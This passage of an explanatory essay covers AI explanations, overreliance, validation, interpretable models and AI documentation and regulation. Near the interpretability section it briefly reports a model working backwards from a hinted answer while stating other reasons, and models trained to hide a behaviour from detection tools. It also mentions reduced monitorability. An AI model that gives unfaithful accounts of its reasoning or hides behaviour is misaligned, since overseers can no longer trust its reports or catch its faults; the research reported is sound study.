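Two-sided explanations are still a reasonable idea. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of ten clinicians in which evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and helped the clinicians match their trust to the AI's reliability. But the case against a right answer can consist only of mistakes that someone might make. For a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly, the two-sided explanation included warnings about misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but did not point to either mistake in the solution. A reader who cannot check the calculus may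 take these warnings as evidence that the answer is wrong. Participants with two-sided explanations rejected 32% of the right answers.

How much that doubt hurts people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates, readers of two-sided explanations would judge 66% of its answers correctly. Accepting every answer would make them correct 90% of the time. The 66% is only illustrative, since people would probably trust such a model more. Still, it shows why we can't use results from an AI that is wrong half the time to decide how a much more accurate one should present its answers.

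### Reading an explanation as a sign of competence

People may accept wrong advice because an explanation makes the system seem competent. If so, explanations should make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, whatever the explanations contain. Palod and colleagues cite two earlier studies with results of this kind. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was correct, and Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same for explanations by language models.

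The participants' ratings in Palod and colleagues' study also fit this account, because people were rating how plausible the explanations seemed. In 83.0% of cases, people who saw a one-sided explanation said that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The explanation could not have shown them this, because a different model wrote it from only the problem and the answer. Only 56.5% of the ratings for full reasoning traces were favourable, although the trace was the only explanation that came from the process of answering.

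Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found its reasoning trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not. The trace may have persuaded them, or those who already believed the answer may have been more inclined to call its trace helpful.

This mechanism does not explain the results of Jabbour and colleagues. If heat maps made any prediction seem more competent, they should have made the biased models more harmful. But clinicians who saw the maps did slightly better than those who did not, so the maps seem to have had little effect.

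### Lack of expertise

Alternatively, readers may not know enough to recognise a bad explanation. This fits the clinicians better. Someone who has never heard that a model can learn age as a shortcut may see highlighted bones and assume the AI has found something subtle. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians might need explanations in words or more training with explanations.

Medical expertise alone does not seem to be enough to catch a model's errors, however. The 35 neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from heat maps, and the 92 radiologists relied on wrong suggestions as much with explanations as without them. A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like but may not know how a model can fail. Warning people about such failures may not be enough either. In the experiment with signals planted in dog photographs, people who had been warned and saw heat maps still gave the faulty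 model a neutral rating.

Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who said they already knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time, accuracy was 47.4% with no explanation, 61.7% with a full trace and 64.0% with a two-sided explanation. Among those who said they could not solve it, the corresponding figures were 46.7%, 58.9% and 56.7%. Both kinds of explanation seem to have helped most when people had some relevant knowledge but not the answer. This is consistent with a lack of expertise limiting how much explanations help, although people who could not solve the problem also did better with these explanations than with none. These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so the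 pattern is only suggestive.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) provides the best evidence for the claim in its title. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer take less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also depended on how much money was at stake.

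A maze suits this purpose well, because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. The same reasoning can be applied to the invented lender. Let *r* be the time an officer needs to assess an application from scratch, *v* the time needed to check the AI's recommendation using its explanation, *p* the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and *L* the time that an undetected mistake will cost the officer later. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when

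$$v < r \quad \text{and} \quad v < pL$$

Suppose a full assessment takes 20 minutes, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and each mistake takes up an hour of the officer's time. Catching the mistakes would save an average of 3 minutes per application, so an officer who has to redo the whole assessment to check a recommendation will accept it instead. If the explanation lists the income and debt figures behind the recommendation and the officer can compare them with the documents in 2 minutes, checking is worthwhile. If the full assessment took only 1 minute, the officer could do it every time and would not need the explanation.

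This account fits the medical results well. A heat map of a chest X-ray shows which parts of the image influence the model's output, but a doctor who wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia must still examine the X-ray. Because the map makes the diagnosis only slightly easier to check, it should have little effect on overreliance. It does make it easier to notice that a model is using the wrong part of the image, but clinicians must first know to look for this.

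The account fits Palod and colleagues' study less well. Most participants could not check the answers with reasonable effort, yet they accepted more of the correct ones when they saw a trace. They may have followed some of the steps or noticed signs such as hesitation in the text. The increase could also be due to chance.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made an AI's verdicts easy to check by giving people the evidence. Participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its degree of certainty. With one click, they could open the two documents on which the verdict was based. In the first version of the task, people had to decide whether each claim was true. In trial sessions with five people, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI because they could easily answer the question themselves.

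The researchers therefore asked participants instead whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and gave them at most five minutes per claim. The main experiment had 208 participants. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain (for example, because the two documents conflicted), and some saw neither. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong.

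Participants in one experiment used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. An explanation can therefore discourage checking if it looks good enough to replace the evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this experiment, argues that researchers should measure whether an explanation is useful separately from whether it is faithful or plausible.

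Participants reported what they found useful, which doesn't show how many errors they caught. The researchers had also found two relevant documents for each claim beforehand, and finding documents is often the slow part of fact-checking. Fewer people check when they have to follow links. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources, but opened at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time. The names of reputable sources may have influenced them more than the sources' contents.

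Because checking takes time, we can also expect people to catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve. If only 1% of the lender's recommendations are wrong, checking saves the officer an average of 36 seconds per application, so even the two-minute comparison takes longer than it saves. This calculation counts only the officer's losses. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses may lose far more than an hour but has no say in whether the officer checks.

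## Does trust require understanding how a system reaches its decisions?

A loan officer who has no time to check each recommendation has to decide whether to trust the system as a whole. Post-hoc explanations are of little use to her, because they often misrepresent how the system reached its decisions and seldom help people catch mistakes. She might need a better way to understand the system, or she might only need evidence that it works.

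### Four answers

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires understanding because it is more than reliance. People rely on a barista to get an order right, and for that only competence matters. To trust someone, they need good reason to believe that the person is competent and will also act on their behalf. His example is a broker who earns a good return for a client committed to fighting climate change, but does so by knowingly investing in fossil fuels. The client has reason to feel betrayed, so how and why someone does a job matters for trust. If a model predicts disease better than doctors but nobody knows how, people may have reason to rely on it but not to trust it.

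He asks for only a modest understanding. A patient needs the reasons for one decision, not the biology behind it, and can depend on other people to judge those reasons. The patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who can interpret the model's explanations. The technician is the weak point in this chain, because if the explanations are unfaithful, the doctor and the patient will rely on the technician's mistake.

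Newman argues in the Brookings article that explainability "may be necessary" for trust but is unlikely to be sufficient. Understanding how a biased model reached a result does not remove the bias. She also wants testing, independent audits and liability rules, and thinks users should not have to judge whether a system's process is good enough.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that understanding a model's workings is neither necessary nor sufficient. Shen treats an AI system as a tool, and trust as a prediction about its behaviour. The user specifies a contract, such as "rank applicants accurately", and then estimates

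$$P(\text{the model fulfils the contract} \mid \mathcal{B})$$

where 𝓑 is all the evidence about how the model behaves, including test results, mathematical proofs and anything learned by inspecting it. Shen distinguishes four levels of access to a model. The loan examples are invented:

| Level | Access | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | An applicant who thinks a person decided |
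| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only in a limited way | An applicant who can submit one application |
| 2 | Can run it at will | An outside tester with unlimited queries |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its workings | An engineer with an interpretable model |

Shen argues that Level 2 is sufficient, and Level 3 unnecessary, because someone who can run the model on any input can collect whatever evidence the contract requires. Shen also argues that understanding a complicated model without running it is not enough, just as programmers still test code they have read. Shen concedes that people can judge a simple model by inspection alone, so the paper's claim that running the model is "necessary" applies only to complicated ones.

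This dispute is partly about words, since Shen's "trust" is close to von Eschenbach's "reliance". But Shen sets aside the intentions of the company using the software as a separate and harder problem, and a refused loan applicant faces that problem. The applicant is at level 0 or 1, and the lender she is complaining about controls access to the model.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, which are models that nobody can follow. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes uses, no one should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

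### England's exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked their students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then standardised the grades with a statistical method. A diagram from an exam board, Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), gives the main steps:

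1. Take the grades that the school's students achieved from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust this distribution for differences in earlier attainment between those students and the class of 2020.
3. Fit the 2020 students into the adjusted distribution in the order of their ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 mathematics students, and the first two steps produce 15% As, 30% Bs, 40% Cs and 15% Ds. The top three students get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last three a D. The best student cannot get an A*, the highest grade, no matter how good she is.

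The method lowered thousands of A-level results, and students protested in cities around the country. On 17 August the government agreed to use teachers' estimates instead, according to AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020). Newman cites the case as evidence that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. She writes that students were outraged to learn that a simple algorithm had favoured rich schools by giving weight to schools' past results.

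The method's outline was simple, but FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020) lists the technical report at 319 pages, and Ofqual published it only on the day students received their A-level results. In Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*, Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society complained of a "lack of transparency around the process". The people who rejected the method had therefore not been free to study it in advance.

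The claim about rich schools is also uncertain. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared final grades with teachers' estimates and found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups. The differences were larger for better-off students at grades A and A*, and for poorer students at lower grades. These are averages for large groups, so they do not show whether the method held back outstanding students at schools with weak records.

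That objection came from understanding the method correctly. A student could see that other people's results limited her own grade, and reject the method for that reason even if it was accurate on average. This fits von Eschenbach's view that both the reliability of a decision and how it is made matter. It also supports Newman's claim that understanding is insufficient. It does not undermine Rudin's position, because people could identify the fault and argue about it.

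Shen could reply that direct testing would have exposed the same fault. A tester could keep a student's rank the same, change her school's past results and see her grade change. But the tester would have to think of this test, whereas anyone who read the three steps could see the problem. Testing the grades for accuracy was even harder, because there were no 2020 exam results to compare them with.

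### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial is a much better case for trusting outcomes. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, an AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

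The researchers then waited to see which women developed interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening had not detected but that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This allowed them to calculate

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
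| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found a larger share of the cancers and, since specificity was equal, did so without a meaningful increase in false alarms. In an earlier analysis, the AI also reduced their reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

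Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for many years, so the increase does not translate directly into better health. The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main measure, was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

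This is still strong evidence for using the system, and it fits Shen's position because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the AI computes its scores. Von Eschenbach could answer that women in the trial trusted the screening service, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

People also want different things from the decision in the two cases. A woman who attends screening wants the service to find any cancer without needlessly calling her back, and later diagnoses are a good check on whether it did. She has little reason to object to the visual pattern that revealed a tumour, but a student or loan applicant can reasonably object to the basis of a decision, such as a school's past results or a sentence about religion. Evidence of accurate outcomes is therefore a stronger reason for trust in screening than in grading or lending.

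### Validation instead of explanation

Several researchers want regulators to put more weight on this kind of evidence. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) define validation as ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They argue validation is often more practical than explanation, because testers can measure outputs even when nobody can follow the computation. In their view, an explainable system that nobody has validated may be useful for experiments but is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. They propose independent testing before and after a system goes into use, with liability for failures. They also warn that validation should not be used to justify keeping systems opaque when explaining them would be affordable and useful.

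Afroogh and colleagues compare AI with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Doctors have used it safely for decades without completely understanding how it works, because clinical testing established that it is effective. In the same way, qualified experts could test and certify an AI system, and users could rely on the certificate. Research into how the system works would continue separately.

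One weakness of the comparison is that a paracetamol tablet contains the same drug as the tablets researchers tested, whereas a lender may update its model every month. The applicants also change when unemployment rises or the lender starts advertising to students. A certificate covers the version and conditions the experts tested. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

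Shen's example of changed conditions is early medical models, whose developers tested them on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded they would work at another. Rudin describes a pneumonia model that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which identified the equipment and not the disease. She believes an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this. The experiments with planted hospital tags make her claim hard to accept for post-hoc explanations.

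Rare failures are another difficulty. Suppose testers try *n* cases and see no failures of a certain kind. The highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 faultless tests, a system's true error rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a lender that handles a million applications a year could make 1,000 mistakes. Even the Swedish trial was too small to rule out very rare faults. A fault that affects one woman in 100,000 would have had a 59% chance of affecting none of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group.

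Tests can also miss a failure that is common within a small group. Suppose 2% of the cancers in the AI group occurred in women from one ethnic minority, and screening found only 60% of theirs. The overall figure would still be 80.5% if screening found 80.9% of the cancers in everyone else. Only about eight of the 420 cancers would be in the minority group, too few to establish that screening worked less well for these women.

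The researchers could not check for this because they did not collect information on race or ethnicity. They could compare other groups, such as women with extremely dense breasts, for whom sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The trial covered only one country, one type of mammography device and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Its lead author, Kristina Lång, told ecancer that health services should monitor such systems continuously after introducing them.

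These gaps are a reason to test more widely and keep testing, but testing cannot cover every case in advance. A model that people can read has an advantage because they can work out what it would do in a case nobody has tested.

### When a simple model is accurate enough

The loan model from the first SHAP example is easy to write as an interpretable scorecard:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 10 |
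| Income of £30,000 instead of £45,000 | +10 |
| Missed payment | +20 |
| Both of these together | +30 more |

The refused applicant still scores 70, but she can now see that either a clean payment record or the higher income would have brought her score below the limit of 40, which the SHAP values did not show. The scorecard is clearer than the original model and equally accurate, because it makes the same decisions.

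Rudin argues that this is often possible with real data. She calls it a "myth" that more complicated models are necessarily more accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as income, age and past debts. One of her examples is a 2018 competition held by FICO, a credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well on this data, and one of them won a prize, an additive model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

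Rudin's best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
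4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules *f* that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

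Matching COMPAS's accuracy shows that courts do not need a secret tool, but it does not show that simple models can match complicated machine learning. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would be interpretable if its maker published it. The FICO result is more relevant to how simple and complicated models compare, and Rudin cites other research in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

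Her theoretical argument starts from the fact that many models usually fit limited data almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. That is a reason to look for an interpretable model, though the search may not find one.

A readable model can still be unfair. People can see and challenge the first CORELS rule, which treats young men differently from young women, but they can't see from the list how the rules affect racial groups. Prior offences can act as a proxy for race, so an auditor would still have to count the predictions for each group. In experiments that Shen cites, participants also put too much trust in transparent models and were less able to correct the models' mistakes.

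Rudin's argument is harder to apply to photographs, because a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a person. She describes a neural network for recognising birds that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species. So far, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A viewer can check which parts the network compared, but may not know whether colour, shape or lighting made two heads count as alike, because the network learns its own measure of similarity.

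No short list of rules can do what a language model does when it reads a CV or answers a medical question that a patient has phrased in their own words. Rudin's rule bans a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists, so it would allow one here. A lender could still limit the language model to copying income and debts from an applicant's documents, then have an officer check the figures and use a scorecard to make the decision.

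*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, states the rule more strictly. An organisation could use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives only if it proved that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This would be almost impossible to prove, since failing to find such a model does not show that none exists. Taken literally, the rule could keep the Swedish screening system out of use despite its results. Rudin's weaker proposal is more workable. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers and regulators could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of clarity.

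### Looking inside complicated models

When no simple model is adequate, researchers can try to understand the complicated one directly. Afroogh and colleagues define this approach, mechanistic interpretability, as the attempt to identify how a model's internal components work together to produce its output. They consider it legitimate science as long as researchers don't present findings about the model as findings about the world.

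The most useful results of interpretability research so far are evidence against a model or its stated reasons. For example, it showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from a hinted answer. Shen explains why negative findings are especially informative. If a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, we can predict that it will fail on pictures without spoons. But even dozens of signs that a model has learned sensible things do not establish that it will behave well in general, because it may also have learned something that nobody found.

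Current tools for internal analysis also miss a lot. In the experiment with 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, these tools did worse overall than the best prompting tools. A lender could use internal analysis to find suspicious patterns and then test whether they affect decisions. If it found none, it could not yet treat that as proof that its language model ignores religion.

### Explanations and the feeling of trust

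Organisations might still want explanations because they hope these will make customers trust a system more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This is weak by the scale in the paper's results section, though Atf and Lewis call it "moderate" in the abstract. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

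The results also varied a great deal. Atf and Lewis estimate that the studies' true correlations have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. The true correlation in a new study of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to what an explanation would do for any particular product.

Trust may have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it. This resembles von Eschenbach's chain of trust, in which people judge the institution because they cannot judge the technology.

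Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, which record how people feel about a system, not whether it deserves their trust. People may also rate explanations highly because they already trust the system, so the correlation does not show which caused the other. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

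Explanations should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones, so a positive correlation is the wrong goal. Suppose half of a group of models are good and half are bad, and explanations raise trust in each good model by one point and lower it in each bad one by one point. Trust has moved in the right direction for every model, but the average change is zero. If explanations instead raised trust in every model by half a point, the average change would be positive, but people would be no better at telling good models from bad ones.

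## Does openness about how a system was built and tested earn trust?

Women in the Swedish trial could not judge the screening software themselves, but the researchers published how they tested it, on how many women and with what results. The invented lender could do the same for its loan model. It would then be giving out facts that no explanation of a single refusal contains:

| What the lender could disclose | Invented example |
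|---|---|
| Purpose | Scores applications for personal loans up to £10,000; not tested on business loans |
| Source of the data | 80,000 past loans bought from two banks |
| Who labelled it | Staff at each bank, one counting a default after 60 days without payment and the other after 90 |
| Alternatives rejected | A scorecard that was one percentage point less accurate |
| Results by group | Accuracy for each sex, age band and ethnic group, with the number of people tested |
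| Known failures | Often underestimates freelancers' income |
| Changes after release | Retrained in March, after which approvals of under-25s fell by 4 points |
| Who is responsible | The head of credit risk, with an address for complaints |

An engineer who reads that the loans came from two banks has a reason to compare the banks' records, and might find that one bank typed postcodes without a space. DeGrave and colleagues similarly came to suspect the COVID-19 models because of where the X-rays came from.

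### From datasheets to system cards

The idea of a standard document for such facts comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists the datasheet's questions, which include who paid for the dataset, whether it holds every possible case or only a sample, whether it identifies people by gender or race, and whether personal information came from the people themselves or from a third party.

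A datasheet can also record choices that are hard to see in the finished data. Suppose 5% of the past loans have no income figure. The lender's team could delete those loans, or fill each gap with the most common income, which would make unusual borrowers look typical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing down which option the team chose and why it rejected the other, so the next user doesn't have to reconstruct the decision.

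This documentation takes work. A full datasheet has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The researchers completed datasheets for three popular datasets, including the German credit and COMPAS records, but found that the approach did not scale with limited resources, so they used a shorter format for the many other datasets in their survey.

Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as groups of people for whom performance may differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The model details include the version, the people responsible for the model and how to contact them (*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, 2022).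 The first two example cards described a smile detector and a toxic comment detector.

The largest AI companies now publish a system card with each major model, covering the model and its safeguards. These cards can contain bad news, such as the drop in monitorability described earlier, which OpenAI disclosed in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. In the latest, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company admitted that a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

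A lender that builds a loan assistant on one of these models cannot just pass on the system card, because the card's tests of the general model don't cover the instructions, applicant data and cut-off score that the lender chose.

### Ninety-five per cent for whom?

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report results separately for different groups, because an average can be good while one group's results are bad. Let *w* be a group's share of users, *a<sub>g</sub>* the accuracy for that group and *a<sub>r</sub>* the accuracy for everyone else. Overall accuracy is

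$$A = w\,a_g + (1-w)\,a_r$$

Suppose the lender advertises 95% accuracy, but the model is right for only 75% of a group that makes up a tenth of users. Accuracy for the rest is then

$$a_r = \frac{0.95 - 0.1 \times 0.75}{0.9} \approx 97.2\%$$

Of 10,000 users, 1,000 belong to the group, and 250 of them get a wrong decision. The other 9,000 users get 250 wrong decisions in total. A tenth of the users therefore get half of the errors, which the advertised figure does not show.

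It could be worse. If the model were right about everybody else, all 500 errors would fall on the group and its accuracy would be 50%. In general, the overall figure guarantees only that

$$a_g \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{w}$$

A model with 95% overall accuracy could still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% or less of its users.

Results by group are useful only if they are reported with the number of people tested in each group. If a group makes up 10% of users, a test on 1,000 users would include about 100 of its members, and a result of 75% for them would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way. Women over 60 within that group might be 1% of users, so the test would include about ten of them, and the margin for the same result would be roughly 27 points.

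The lender should also separate wrongful refusals from loans that later default, because the two hurt different people, although wrongful refusals are hard to count. It can report only on groups it has recorded, and the Swedish researchers had not recorded ethnicity.

### How much developers disclose

Since 2023, an academic team has scored the makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) on which of 100 kinds of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025.

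| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that 2025 was the first year the team changed the criteria. The team also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI that year. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs reported the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Most companies that appeared in both editions lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

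IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Seven companies filled in their own reports and tended to score higher than the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers gathered the information. A company can therefore score low because it declined to take part, as well as because it keeps secrets.

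Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. These gaps matter for the lender's table, where the source of the data comes near the top. Companies disclosed more about tests, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Suppose a model saw 200 of a test's 1,000 questions in training and answers all of those correctly. If it gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 76%, and a reader who doesn't know about the overlap will expect too much of it on new questions.

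Open-weight models are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Anyone can still run and test an open-weight model directly, but not a model whose weights are secret, however good its documentation.

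Companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four such companies earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for openness about the resources used to build their models. This may be because a bank buying software can refuse to sign until it gets answers, while a member of the public can only accept the terms or leave. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models the index covered. Newer models have since come out, so the scores describe companies' habits in 2025, not the documentation of current models.

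### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making the lender's table compulsory. For high-risk uses such as credit scoring, Annex IV requires technical documentation on the system's purpose, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the data, accuracy for particular groups, and changes over the system's life. The annex even uses the word "datasheets". The developer must give this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it, so a refused applicant would not see it. The European Commission has also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which include these duties.

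The Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, who since August 2025 have had to publish a summary of the content they used to train new models. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models scored slightly higher in the 2025 index, but mostly because they disclosed more about areas like usage policies.

American states have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. The New York and California requirements below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois requirements come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

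| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

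Illinois is the first state to require such audits. All three laws mainly address catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build, and they do not require a lender to publish anything about its loan model. They also allow some secrecy. California lets a company redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years.

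### Does disclosure change what people do?

There is little direct evidence on whether documentation makes people trust a system more, and even less on whether it helps them trust the systems that deserve it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Downloads measure developers' interest, but they don't show whether anyone read the section on limitations, or whether a model lost users because its card reported bad results for one group.

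The evidence about developers' own conduct is better. After the first transparency index, the team asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 edition, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that appeared in both years disclosed something new, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. This shows that developers will release more when someone asks and publishes the answers, but disclosure fell a year later, and there is no evidence here that the systems themselves got any better.

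To test whether documentation helps people find faults, a proper experiment would give it to one group of auditors, withhold it from another and count how many planted errors each group found. The best substitute is a case such as the COVID-19 X-rays, where knowing the source of the data led investigators directly to the problem. This helped because the investigators were experts who then ran tests.

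Few other people will read the documents. Anthropic's August report has 186 pages, which would take more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that even model cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. But the refused applicant does not have to read everything herself if a journalist, a consumer group or a rival lender does and can publicise what it finds. Similarly, most savers never open company accounts but benefit from the analysts who do. This works only where someone has a reason to look, and a small lender's documentation may attract no such reader.

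### Why a company's own account is weak evidence

A developer chooses what to test and which results to publish. Even an honest one may not look for a fault that would be expensive to fix. So the value of a clean report depends on how likely the report would have been to reveal a fault if there were one. Let π be the share of systems with a serious fault and *d* the chance that a check finds and discloses it. If sound systems always get a clean report, the probability that a system with a clean report is nevertheless faulty is

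$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a fifth of lending models have a serious fault. If lenders' own reports reveal one fault in ten, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 18%. If an outside auditor would reveal seven in ten, a clean audit lowers it to about 7%. These figures are invented, but they show why publishing more documentation may not earn trust, since the documentation has to come from a process that would have given a different result for a bad system.

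The usual answer to the problem of self-reporting is that outsiders must check what companies claim. Anthropic has allowed this to an unusual extent, and the results show how much an audit can add and how much a company can still withhold.

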